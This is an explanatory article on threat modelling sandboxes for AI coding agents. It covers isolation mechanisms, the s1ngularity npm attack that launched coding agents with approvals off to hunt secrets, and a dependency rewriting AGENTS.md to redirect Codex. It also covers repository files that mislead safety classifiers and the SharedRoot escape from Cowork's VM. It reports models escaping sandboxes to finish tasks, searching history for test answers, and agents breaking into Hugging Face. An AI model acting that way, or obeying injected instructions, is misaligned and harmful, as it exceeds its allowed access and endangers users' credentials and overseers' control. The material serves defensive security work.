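# Threat modelling AI coding-agent sandboxes when everything inside is hostile, including the harness

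## What it means to treat everything inside a coding-agent sandbox as hostile

An AI coding agent is a language model that does software work by reading and editing files, running commands and using the network. The model itself only produces text. A program called the harness sends it instructions, turns its replies into commands, returns the results and often holds the rules on which commands need a person's approval. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are well-known harnesses. Since an agent runs code that no human has read, some developers put it in a sandbox, an execution environment in which an outside mechanism limits access to files, the network and the host machine.

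Threat modelling means writing down what a system has to protect, against whom, and which parts the protection depends on. For a sandbox, the result is a security contract. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* specifies five entries for it: the assets to protect, the effects the workload may have, the boundary where trust changes, the trusted computing base, and the remaining assumptions. The trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure would break a guarantee. In the strictest threat model for a coding agent, none of those components runs inside the sandbox. An attacker may control the generated code, repository files, third-party packages and harness at the same time, and coordinate them.

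### An example job

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a repository, install the package that the fix needs, and open a pull request (a proposal to merge the change, which reviewers read on a code-hosting service such as GitHub). *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists files, a shell, package managers, Git and a language runtime among the usual contents of a sandbox. The agent reads the bug report and the failing test, edits source files, requests the package from a registry, reruns the test, pushes a branch and writes a summary.

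The bug report, the package and the model's replies enter the sandbox, and from then on they count as part of the inside. Claims go out. A claim is any assertion from a component inside the sandbox, and this small job produces at least seven.

| What goes out | What it claims | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the package registry | The job needs this package | The request serves some other purpose |
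| Token count for the model calls | The job used this much | The harness left some calls out |
| Exit code of the test run | The test passed | A program reported success without running the test |
| Access token shown to the code host | The agent is acting, within its permissions | Another process holds the token, or it permits more than its description states |
| Changed files | They fix the bug and do nothing else | One of them affects a tool that later runs on the host |
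| Log | These commands ran, and no others | The program that writes the log skipped some lines |
| Final summary | The task is done and the rules were kept | Any of the above |

Claims made inside the sandbox are still useful there. The agent needs the exit code to decide whether to keep working, and a wrong one mostly wastes time. But before anything outside the sandbox acts on a claim, for example by merging the branch or paying the bill, the claim needs external validation, which is a check against evidence that the sandbox cannot alter. Agreement among the claims is not enough, because a single compromised process can write an exit code, a log and a summary that all show a passing test.

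### Isolation layers

The word "sandbox" covers mechanisms of very different strength, and sometimes no mechanism at all. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) points out that the literature on agents also uses it for environments that a language model only simulates. In the source code of the OpenCode harness, it refers to separate working copies of a Git repository. OpenCode relies on permission rules and has no operating-system isolation, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven harnesses. Claude Code has such isolation, but the user must turn it on.

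Sandboxing mechanisms differ mostly in which kernel the untrusted code calls. The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and devices, and programs request its services through system calls. The lightest sandboxes run the code on the host and have the host's kernel refuse some requests. Seatbelt works this way on macOS. On Linux, Landlock restricts access to files and network ports, and seccomp filters system calls.

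A container gives a group of processes a restricted view of the machine. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that Linux namespaces provide separate process IDs, network, mount points and user IDs, while control groups cap the resources the processes use. Code in the container still makes system calls to the host's kernel, so it may be able to exploit a flaw in that kernel. gVisor places a user-space kernel between the code and the host's kernel. This is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself instead of passing them to the host. A microVM such as Firecracker gives the workload its own stripped-down Linux kernel on virtual hardware. An attacker who controls that kernel still has to break the virtual machine monitor, the program that provides the virtual hardware, before reaching the host. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) notes that Amazon uses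 Firecracker to run its customers' code.

In its developer documentation, Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, rates gVisor and virtual machines "excellent" if set up correctly, its own operating-system sandbox "good", and containers as dependent on their setup. That ranking is a reasonable rule of thumb. Prasakis agrees that containers are weaker than microVMs but does not rank Seatbelt, which shares the host's kernel but enforces its policy inside that kernel. All of these ratings cover only whether code can escape from the sandbox to the host, not what it may send over the network or which keys it holds. The example job needs a network connection and a credential, so even a perfect microVM would solve only part of the problem.

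### What "hostile" assumes

Treating a component as hostile means designing the system on the assumption that the component will do the most harmful thing its access permits, with full privileges inside the sandbox and the help of everything else there. The assumption is based on the component's position in the system and implies no wrongdoing by the model or its vendor, so it applies equally to a harness with a spotless record. Even under this assumption, a component can cross the sandbox boundary only through a permitted channel or a flaw in the mechanism that enforces the boundary.

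The assumption can become true in several ways. One is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. This works because the developer's request, the bug report and a package's README all reach the model as text in one context, and nothing reliably marks which parts are instructions and which are data. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) locates the danger in contexts that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The example job has all three. Model training has made injection rarer but has not ended it, and an attacker who can post to a public bug tracker can try a hundred times. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on one benchmark attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5 to 6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts.

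Those figures also depend on the instruction coming from somewhere other than the user. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had no departure to detect.

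A poisoned package can do harm even if the model does nothing malicious, because its install script runs with whatever access the agent has, before any code in the repository calls the package. Prasakis mentions a variant in which the model invents a package name and the package installed under that name is malware.

The harness can also fail by itself. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code acted on input from a project folder before the user had answered whether they trusted the folder. Claude Code wrongly treated configuration files as the user's own because they were on the user's disk. The fix was to delay reading or executing them until the user consents.

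Finally, the model may do harm that no attacker asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS, on the premise that the reason an agent turns hostile is "immaterial". The threat model treats the agent as a fully privileged adversary inside the sandbox, whether the cause is an injection, a hallucination or something else. This is reasonable, since nobody outside can tell the causes apart at the moment of the harmful act. The evidence about them (the prompt, the reasoning, the log) is inside the sandbox. Knowing the cause would not change the defence either. A defence against only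 one cause leaves the others open, but keeping a key out of the sandbox stops an injected instruction, a malicious package or a model with a creative plan from stealing it there.

The cause of hostile behaviour still matters afterwards to the people who have to retrain the model or remove the package. It also affects how often the sandbox's limits are tested. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a public scheme for scoring sandboxes, distinguishes alignment, which concerns what an agent chooses to do, from sandboxing, which limits what the agent can do once it has chosen badly.

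Prasakis divides the boundary in two. The south boundary faces the host, and the danger runs only from the sandbox to the host's programs and the files the user did not share. The north boundary faces every other machine. Data can leak out across it, attacks can come in, and the sandbox can be used to attack strangers. In the example job, the package request and the pull request cross the north boundary, and the edited files cross the south boundary whenever the sandbox works on a host folder.

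### The reference monitor and the confinement problem

Security engineers faced this problem half a century ago, when the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to run their own programs on the same computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the Air Force, Anderson (1972) observed that commercial systems assumed a "benign environment" in which any violation was an accident. Their controls contained errors and failed against deliberate attacks. The study therefore assumed a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run arbitrary programs, which is a fair description of a compromised coding agent.

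The proposed defence was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to access another program, data or a device against a list of what is authorised. Anderson required it to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

The study applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a device, the program had to call the operating system, which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as the reference monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and teams of testers had already broken into it.

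A harness with approval rules has much the same weaknesses as that operating system. If it runs inside the sandbox, it shares its environment with the code it is supposed to control, so it is hardly tamper-proof. It checks the commands that the model proposes, but when an approved test run starts another program, that program's requests to the kernel don't pass through the harness. A harness with a user interface, plug-ins and a tool router is also not small. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) adds that the check must also apply to the operating system when it acts on a user's behalf. The same requirement would cover a harness, since it constantly acts on the model's behalf.

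A year later, Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked a narrower question: how can a customer run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it passes nothing to the program's owner? He wanted to be able to confine any program so that it could not leak, even if some programs would not work under confinement. Forbidding the program to call any others would be enough, but Lampson called that impractical. He replaced it with transitivity: if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the called program must be confined too. For a coding agent, the limits must therefore apply to every process that the package manager or the test runner starts.

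Lampson also listed ways to leak data that no access rule blocks. For example, a program's owner has to receive a bill, so the program can encode data in the amount. A fixed format can cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, though closing it entirely takes much more. The example job has a far wider channel in the pull request, which is meant to carry text and code out of the sandbox. A sandbox can control where the pull request goes and how large it is, but it cannot ensure that the text contains only a bug fix.

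### The substitution test

A practical test of any guarantee about a sandbox is whether it would still hold if a program written by an attacker replaced the harness. The program would have the same files, credentials and network connection as the harness, and everything outside the sandbox would stay the same.

Suppose the contract for the example job promises that the agent asks a person before it pushes a branch. If the harness does the asking, that promise fails, because a hostile harness can skip the question. A promise that the agent cannot read the developer's other folders still holds if those folders are absent from the virtual machine, and a token budget still holds if an outside service counts the tokens. According to *Harness Engineering*, Gemini CLI removes environment variables whose names look like keys or secrets before each command. This helps against a poisoned package but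 not against a replaced harness, because the harness does the removing and already has the secrets.

Boundary-Bench, the test framework in *Permission Denied* (2026), sets limits that hold even when everything inside the sandbox is hostile, because they don't depend on which program is running there. It applies operating-system restrictions to existing coding benchmarks and measures how they affect an agent's success and costs. Network traffic goes through a proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure. Files outside a small workspace are read-only, and the agent runs as an ordinary user who cannot regain administrator rights. Every process the agent starts inherits these limits, as transitivity requires. Grading runs outside the sandbox. The framework doesn't tell the agent about the policy, so each limit appears to it as an ordinary failure.

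A guarantee can hold and still be too weak. An attacker's program can stay within all of those limits and still write a subtly wrong patch.

### Cooperative and enforced limits

Limits that fail the test are often cooperative, meaning they work only if the process complies with them. A common example is an environment variable that contains the address of a proxy. Well-behaved programs send their traffic to that address, but any other program can ignore the variable and connect directly. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* reflects this distinction in its scores, which rate the strength of seven sandbox layers (compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and audit) from 0 to 4. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the vendor Coder, dates the scheme to March 2026 and describes each level.

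| Score | Kind of limit | After the harness is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing to lose |
| 1 | Cooperative, such as a proxy setting | Fails, since the new program ignores it |
| 2 | Software that the process cannot bypass from within but an operator can reconfigure | Holds if the software and its settings are out of the sandbox's reach |
| 3 | Kernel rules that nobody can undo once they apply | Holds if something other than the harness applied them and the kernel has no usable flaw |
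| 4 | Structural: the resource does not exist inside | Holds unless the attacker breaks the outer layer |

The right-hand column is an addition to the scheme, and the row for level 3 shows why it is needed. The score measures how hard a mechanism is to undo, but not who switches it on. The taxonomy gives Claude Code a 3 for compute isolation, files and network. Anthropic explains that a privileged process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox. The kernel's rules strongly restrict the command but don't bind that process, so an attacker who controls the process can run the command without them.

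Scoring each layer separately exposes gaps that the word "sandboxed" hides. E2B, a hosted service built on Firecracker, scores 4 for compute isolation but 1 for credentials, because it stores secrets in environment variables that the agent can read. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* says the most common setup combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and raw credentials, which gives a false sense of security. The individual scores may be unreliable, because the project marks them as pending community review and, according to TechRadar, nearly all of them are based on documentation, with little hands-on testing.

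### The cost on a developer's laptop

The main objection to this approach is that sandboxes are too slow and too hard to set up for everyday work. Wang and Zheng describe a laptop on which one task may start dozens of short commands a minute. In their comparison, a sandbox takes about 300 milliseconds to start with Docker, 200 with gVisor and 100 with Firecracker, compared with 6 for Sandlock, their own tool, which uses Linux kernel rules. Containers also need images and configuration, and developers often can't freely use administrator rights on their own machines.

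In Prasakis's survey of 68 coding-agent users, 26 currently used a sandbox and 35 never had. Among the non-users, 60% had not considered one and about a quarter thought the benefit was too small for the effort. He recruited respondents through his own network and university forums, and a third of them worked in security, so the share of ordinary developers who use a sandbox may well be lower.

Some of a sandbox's overhead depends on how people deploy it. Giving every command a fresh sandbox repeats the start-up delay each time, whereas a microVM that stays up for the whole session, as SideKernel's does, boots only once. Without a sandbox, though, a person has to approve actions one at a time. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these requests and became less attentive as they saw more of them. Adding an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code cut the requests by 84%.

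The remaining drawbacks of treating everything in the sandbox as hostile are real, and a contract may assume a weaker adversary if it says so openly. Anderson made choosing the threats the first step in building a secure system, before any design work. SideKernel instead still assumes a fully hostile agent but promises less protection. It shares the current folder with the sandbox and accepts in writing that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything there. It also forwards network ports to the host automatically, accepting the risk that a malicious agent could expose a service that way.

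Sandlock assumes a weaker adversary. Wang and Zheng trust the host's kernel, Sandlock's supervisor process and the agent runtime that embeds it, and they exclude kernel vulnerabilities and side channels. They concede that their memory limits are adequate for buggy code but that control groups are stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust kernel memory. These assumptions may be reasonable for a developer who wrote the runtime and is worried about packages. The threat model doesn't cover a harness that loads strangers' plug-ins into its own process, because it trusts that process.

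## The s1ngularity attack of 2025: a dependency that put coding agents to work

In August 2025, an attacker used a poisoned package, Nx, to take over coding agents on other people's machines. Nx is a build tool that developers install from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's post-mortem for the maintainers, reports about 6 million installs a week. The attack is named after the repositories where the stolen data appeared. It hit ordinary developer machines and continuous-integration (CI) servers, which build and test code automatically, rather than sealed sandboxes. It is therefore evidence of how a package and a harness can combine in an attack, but not of whether a sandbox would have contained it.

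### How the attacker published the packages

On 21 August, the Nx team added a GitHub Actions workflow, a job that GitHub runs automatically, to check the titles of pull requests. According to the official advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *MAL-2025-41440* (2025), the workflow treated the title as part of a command, even though any stranger can write one. Somebody pointed out the flaw on X that night, and the team removed the workflow from its main branch the next day. But GitHub ran the version on whichever branch a pull request targeted, and some old branches still had the flaw, which the attacker used on 24 August.

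The title check held no secrets, so the team did not see how the flaw could expose any. But its token had write access to the repository. The attacker used that token to run the workflow that publishes Nx, with altered code that sent out the team's npm token. Two days later the attacker used the npm token to publish eight malicious versions of the main package in about two hours, along with several plug-ins. A user reported the problem at 8:30 p.m. US Eastern time. A team member noticed the report an hour and a half later, and npm removed the malicious versions of the main package at 10:44 p.m.

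Recent genuine versions of Nx carried provenance, a signed record of the pipeline that built them. The malicious versions had none, which Strumpflohner says is how the maintainers knew the packages had not come from their pipeline. Provenance is a good example of external validation because a package cannot forge the signature. But npm installed the unsigned versions anyway, so the missing provenance helped investigators without protecting the victims. Requiring provenance might not have been enough either. If the attacker had published from the hijacked workflow instead of taking the token to use elsewhere, the packages would have come from the real pipeline. Nx has since stopped using npm tokens for publishing, and a person must now approve each release with a second authentication factor.

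### The install script

The malicious package ran a script as soon as npm had installed it. The script collected GitHub and npm tokens and environment variables, and searched for SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for three AI command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approval prompts switched off and asked it to list files that might contain secrets. The script then uploaded what it had collected to a public repository that it created under the victim's GitHub account.

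Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. An editor extension called Nx Console fetched the latest version of Nx whenever the editor opened, to check the version number. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), the first report from a cloud-security company that investigated the attack, found that the script often ran through this extension and sometimes in build pipelines. The advisory also lists AI agents among the programs that may install a package without the user intending it.

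GitHub disabled the repositories the next morning, but almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked a day later. The attacker used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz (*s1ngularity's Aftermath*) and GitGuardian (2025), which searches for leaked credentials, both measured the damage.

| Measure | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked secrets | Over 2,000 | 2,349, about half still valid |
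| Extent of the first leak | Over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories containing secrets |
| Private repositories made public later | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |
| Victims with an AI agent installed | About 50% | 33% |
| Success of the AI step | Under a quarter of cases | File list written on 95 of 366 systems |

The AI agents contributed much less to the attack than its reputation suggests. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that leaked through the AI step, so the script's own search must account for most of the stolen credentials. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini CLI's default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its runs, and in many other cases the agent searched only the Nx folder. These defences in the harness and the model clearly reduced the harm, but they were also easy to probe. The attacker tried at least three wordings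 of the request in one evening, and the wording that mentioned penetration testing led to refusals.

### What shared privileges do to evidence

Docker, which sells a sandbox for coding agents, points out that the attack needed no privilege escalation. The agent was already installed, logged in and able to read the developer's whole home directory. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes such access as normal for coding agents, which run command-line tools with the user's permissions.

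On such a machine, the operating system treats the developer, the harness and an install script as the same user. The harness's log might accurately record that somebody started Claude Code without approvals and asked for a file search, but it could not show whether that was the developer or a package. A package with the same user's rights could also edit the log afterwards, or change the harness's settings before the next session. A compromised harness could also install a malicious version of a package and report a clean one, so neither component's output is evidence about the other.

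Keeping real keys outside the sandbox, as Docker's product does, would have left the script with little to steal, but it would not have made the harness's log more reliable.

### Collusion among components

Collusion here means one attacker uses several components to produce claims that agree. The most important components of a coding job are the generated code, the repository, the dependency (a package the code relies on) and the harness. In the example job, which fixes a failing test and opens a pull request, the attacker can gain something different from each pair of these components.

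| Pair | What one can falsify for the other | Evidence from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency and generated code | The dependency alters the test runner, so a broken fix passes | A new test run on a clean machine with its own runner |
| Generated code and repository | The code rewrites the test that should judge it | The original test, from a copy kept outside |
| Dependency and repository | The dependency rewrites the project's instructions to the agent, which then omits a change from its summary | The code host's comparison of the old and new files |
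| Repository and harness | Misleading files make the harness approve a harmful action | None needed if an outside limit blocks the action whatever the harness decides |
| Dependency and harness | The harness reports a different package version from the one it installed | The registry proxy's record of what it delivered |
| Harness and generated code | The harness shows the developer a different patch from the one it pushes | The patch that the code host received |

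The harness and the model can pass on a false result even when neither is malicious. Suppose the model writes a wrong fix by mistake, and a dependency has altered the test runner so that it always reports success. The harness then accurately records a false exit code, and the model repeats that result in its summary.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team demonstrated an attack on OpenAI's Codex that combined a malicious dependency with instructions in the repository. The dependency changed AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that Codex reads and trusts. According to daily.dev's summary, the new instructions told Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program, ignore the user's actual request and leave the change out of its commit messages and pull-request summary. Comments in the code then influenced the agent that summarised the pull request. OpenAI concluded that the risk was not significantly greater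 than that of an ordinary compromised dependency. That is fair as far as access goes, since NVIDIA concedes that the attacker could already run code. But unlike an ordinary malicious dependency, this one also shaped the pull-request summary, so a reviewer would have to read the changed lines to find the delay.

Suppose each of the four components independently has a 1% chance of being malicious. If each could falsify only its own report, falsifying all four would require four compromises, and the chance of that is one in 100 million. If any component can rewrite the others' reports, one compromise is enough, and the chance rises to about 4%. The 1% is invented, but whatever the figure, agreement among reports from components that share this privilege adds no evidence that an attacker hasn't tampered with them, and every extra component gives the attacker another way in. Comparing the reports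 can still catch honest mistakes, such as a summary that overlooks a crashed test.

### Approval prompts and safety classifiers

Harness vendors now let users replace many approval prompts with a classifier, a model that labels actions as safe or unsafe. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent runs commands labelled safe and asks the user only about the others. Codex has a similar mode, called auto-review, for requests that would otherwise wait for a person's approval.

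In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, showed that the contents of a repository could mislead both. Their *Exploit Brief* reports tests of Claude Code in auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and of Codex in auto-review with GPT-5.5. The researchers used each harness in its standard configuration and asked it to test the security of a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library, to which they had added a harmful program. The documentation presented the program as part of a routine security check, and other files made it look harmless. The agents ran it without asking the user.

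The models mistakenly judged the program by evidence from the same repository that supplied it. Better models did not reliably avoid this mistake. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the official library but ran the program anyway. In others, Opus 4.8 ran the program even though it had noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code.

Khlaaf and Milanov say they repeated the attack successfully many times, but they give no success rate, and they did not try to escape from a sandbox. Their work shows that the classifiers can fail but not how often they do. Anthropic's own figures suggest that misses are not rare. According to *Research Paper Summaries* (2026), the company reports that auto mode's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions in production traffic and lets through 17% of dangerous ones.

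There is also evidence in the classifier's favour. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, using versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. The testers used 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of their 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Sonnet 5 had opposite results in the two studies, which is possible because the attacks were different. The 720 failed attempts are weaker evidence than they seem, because repeated attempts at the same scenario are not independent. If the 72 scenarios are the real sample, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on similar attacks, and an attacker could also use a different kind of attack.

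Even a perfect classifier would not be enough to protect against a hostile harness. The classifier's model may run on the vendor's servers, but the harness chooses what to send it and whether to obey the answer. The s1ngularity script could avoid approvals without deceiving anything, by starting each agent with them switched off. An "approved" entry in the harness's log is therefore an unverified claim, like an exit code.

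The same applies when a person gives the approval. AI Agent Store (2026) describes GhostApproval, a flaw that Wiz disclosed in July 2026. A malicious repository used symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, to make several popular coding assistants write outside the project folder. The edit the user was asked to approve looked ordinary. Wiz recommends that assistants work out the real destination before asking for approval and block writes outside the project. This fixes the flaw if the harness is honest, but a hostile harness may misdescribe the action, so the approval proves only that the user agreed to what was on the screen.

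### Separate users and processes inside the sandbox

The AI Now Institute advises against letting any agent that can execute code read untrusted data. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, also considers that combination flawed, but he rejects the idea that the attack undermines AI's role in defensive security. He blames a specific design in which one process reads untrusted data, executes commands and has sensitive access, with only a classifier as a safeguard. He recommends separating these powers.

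Inside a sandbox, this could mean running the agent, the test runner and the log writer as different users. A package with only the agent's rights could not then overwrite the runner or the log, so faking a test result would take a second compromise. That is a real improvement against an ordinary malicious package. Separate users would also have hindered s1ngularity if the AI agents and their logins had belonged to a user whose files and programs the install script could not access.

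This independence depends on the kernel inside the sandbox, which keeps the users apart. Under the strictest threat model, the attacker has administrator rights inside the sandbox and can alter every user's files, so separate users add no protection. A contract that assumes a weaker attacker can rely on separate users, but it must list the sandbox's kernel and whatever program starts the processes as trusted. If the harness starts them, a hostile harness can run them all as the same user.

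Separate user accounts also give little protection if one runs code that another has written. A test runner with its own account still loads the repository's configuration and the same dependencies, and any malicious code in them runs with the test runner's rights. The remedy is to give the runner its own copy of everything it needs to determine the test results, and to treat the code under test as hostile while it runs.

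The Nx pipeline had a related weakness. The team had kept the npm token out of the title check and out of reach of outsiders' forks, but the title check could still start the publishing job, which held the token, and choose the code it ran. Anyone who separates a checker from an agent has to close the same gap by making sure the agent cannot choose the checker's code, settings or start-up options.

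## Anthropic's Managed Agents and Claude Cowork: where the harness runs

The s1ngularity script could start coding agents with approval prompts switched off because the harness ran on the same machine as the package, under the same user account. Running the harness somewhere else prevents this, and Anthropic has tried it in two products. Managed Agents, released in April 2026, is a hosted service that runs long tasks for customers. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic is now merging into the main Claude app, is a desktop product for general office work.

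Both products first ran the harness inside the sandbox, and Anthropic later moved it out, largely for reliability. The security effects differed because the harness moved to different places. Managed Agents' harness runs on Anthropic's servers, apart from the sandbox, while local Cowork's moved onto the user's computer, which the sandbox was supposed to protect.

### The three parts of Managed Agents

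Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a first version that kept everything in one container. This let the harness edit files directly, and engineers didn't have to design connections between separate services. But if the container failed, the session was lost. When a session got stuck, engineers couldn't tell from outside whether the cause was a bug in the harness, a lost network packet or a dead container. They could have opened a shell in the container to find out more, but it often held customers' data.

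Anthropic then split the service into three parts. The session is an append-only log of everything that has happened. The harness calls Claude and passes on its tool calls. The sandbox runs code and edits files. The harness reaches the sandbox through a single call, `execute(name, input) → string`, which takes a tool's name and input and returns text. If the sandbox's container fails, the harness receives an error and Claude can request a new container. If the harness fails, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

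In the example job, the harness would send Claude the bug report, and Claude would reply with a command to run the failing test. The harness would pass that command to the sandbox, receive the test's output as text, add it to the log and send it to Claude for the next step.

According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the session lets a customer reconstruct a whole run. That is true of the requests and replies. The session log is append-only, so a malicious package in the sandbox can't edit earlier entries, which is a clear improvement on the machines that s1ngularity hit. But the package can still put a false test result into the log. The harness writes the log entries, so a compromised harness could also leave some out or invent others.

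The split also made the service respond faster, which matters because developers often reject sandboxes for being slow. Previously, every session had to wait for its container to start and clone the repository before Claude could begin, even if the session never ran any code. Now the harness requests a container only when Claude needs one. Anthropic reports that the median time to first token, which is the wait before the model's reply begins, fell by about 60%. The 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%. Anthropic gives no absolute times, and coding jobs may not finish much sooner because they need a container almost at once.

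### Where the Git token is

In the single container, code that Claude generated ran alongside the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read the tokens in its own environment variables, and an attacker with those tokens could start new sessions without the old restrictions. Giving the tokens fewer permissions would have reduced the damage, but Anthropic considered this insufficient because it relies on a guess about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps improving. Anthropic decided to keep the tokens out of the sandbox's reach in one of two ways.

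The first applies to tools that Claude uses through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. Anthropic keeps the access tokens for these services in a vault. The harness sends each request to a proxy, along with a separate token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the access token from the vault and calls the service, so the harness never receives the access token.

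The second applies to Git. When the sandbox starts, Anthropic uses the repository's access token to clone the repository and "wire it into the local git remote". A remote is the setting for where Git pulls from and pushes to. The agent can then push without handling the token.

This description does not make clear where the token is stored. Git keeps its remote settings in a file inside the working copy. If the token were part of the remote's address, any program in the sandbox could read it there, even though the agent had never handled it. Anthropic states that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox but does not explain how this is consistent with wiring one into a local remote. Anthropic's official instructions, *Accessing GitHub*, add only that the service's replies never include the token and that customers can replace it during a session.

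Two other descriptions are clearer. The June 2026 post describes a separate vault for GitHub tokens and a proxy that fetches them when needed. *Managed Agents*, a developer reference that appears to be a copy of Anthropic's own material, is the most explicit: the token never enters the container, and a proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after the request has left the sandbox. If that is right, the local remote contains only a route to the proxy. This is the most likely reading, but it still depends on Anthropic's word or a copy of it. A customer could try to disprove the claim by starting a session with a disposable token and searching the sandbox for it, though not finding the token would be weaker evidence that the claim is true.

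Code in the sandbox can use the token without being able to read it. The proxy probably can't distinguish the agent's requests from a malicious package's, so a package could push code too. Keeping the token outside the sandbox still limits the harm considerably. The s1ngularity attacker could use stolen GitHub tokens elsewhere after the install script had finished, but a package that has to go through the proxy can use the token only on the attached repositories and only during the session.

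Within those limits, the damage depends on the token's permissions. *Managed Agents* recommends read access to a repository's contents for cloning, and write access only for pushing. Anthropic instead lists GitHub's `repo` scope as the minimum for cloning a private repository, although that scope also permits writing. The example job needs write access anyway, so the developer should have GitHub block changes to the main branch until a person has reviewed them. GitHub's record of the push shows what the sandbox sent, even if the session log differs.

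### Claude Cowork and the shared disk

Cowork's typical user can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a fixed boundary that did not depend on users approving them. It put Claude in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The system inside a virtual machine is called the guest, and the computer that runs it is the host. Users choose which of their folders Claude may work in.

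Cowork's harness first ran inside the guest virtual machine as an ordinary user. Unlike Claude Code, Cowork had no outside process that could exempt a command from the sandbox, so neither a prompt injection nor a tired user could get a command exempted. But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the harness to the host, where Claude could still answer the user and help fix the problem, and left code execution in the guest. It judged the effect on security to be minimal because the virtual machine still controlled which files and networks the code could reach.

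That judgement depends on how the virtual machine controlled access to files. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the guest could see only the user's workspace and Claude's settings folder on the host. Two months later, researchers at Accomplish AI found that this was true only for ordinary users in the guest. The Hacker News reported that Cowork on macOS shared the Mac's entire disk with the virtual machine, with read and write access. Only root, the Linux administrator account, could see it.

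Each Cowork session ran as a temporary user without administrator rights, and a background program running as root gave that user access to the chosen folders. The virtual machine monitor, usually the hard part to break, already exposed the whole disk to the guest. Only the guest kernel kept Claude's code away from the rest of the disk, by refusing it root's privileges. An attacker who became root inside the virtual machine could therefore reach the whole disk without escaping from the machine in the usual sense.

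The researchers became root through CVE-2026-46331, a known Linux kernel flaw with a severity score of nearly eight out of ten, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. They connected one folder to a new Cowork session and sent a short message. The agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac without a permission prompt. It had the logged-in user's rights, so it could reach SSH keys and cloud credentials. Anthropic kept Cowork's own credentials in the Mac's keychain, outside the guest, but this could not protect keys the user had stored in ordinary files. The researchers named the escape SharedRoot.

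Anthropic had listed six isolation mechanisms for Cowork. Two worked outside the guest kernel and would survive an attacker who became root. Anthropic deliberately kept the four inside the guest minimal because it relied mainly on the outer two. SharedRoot shows that the outer mechanisms did very little to protect files, since they let root in the guest reach everything the Mac's user could.

Under the strictest threat model, where the attacker starts as root in the sandbox, the promise that Claude can reach only the chosen folders fails even without a kernel flaw. A security contract for Cowork would have had to state that this promise depends on trusting the guest kernel, and a reviewer could have questioned the shared disk before anyone found a way to become root.

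The isolation also makes such an attack harder to notice. Companies often install software that monitors their computers for suspicious behaviour, but it can't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that these don't replace live monitoring.

### Anthropic's response to SharedRoot

Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot on 23 July 2026 and estimated that it had exposed about 500,000 macOS users who ran Cowork locally. The estimate covers people who used the vulnerable design, whether or not they were attacked.

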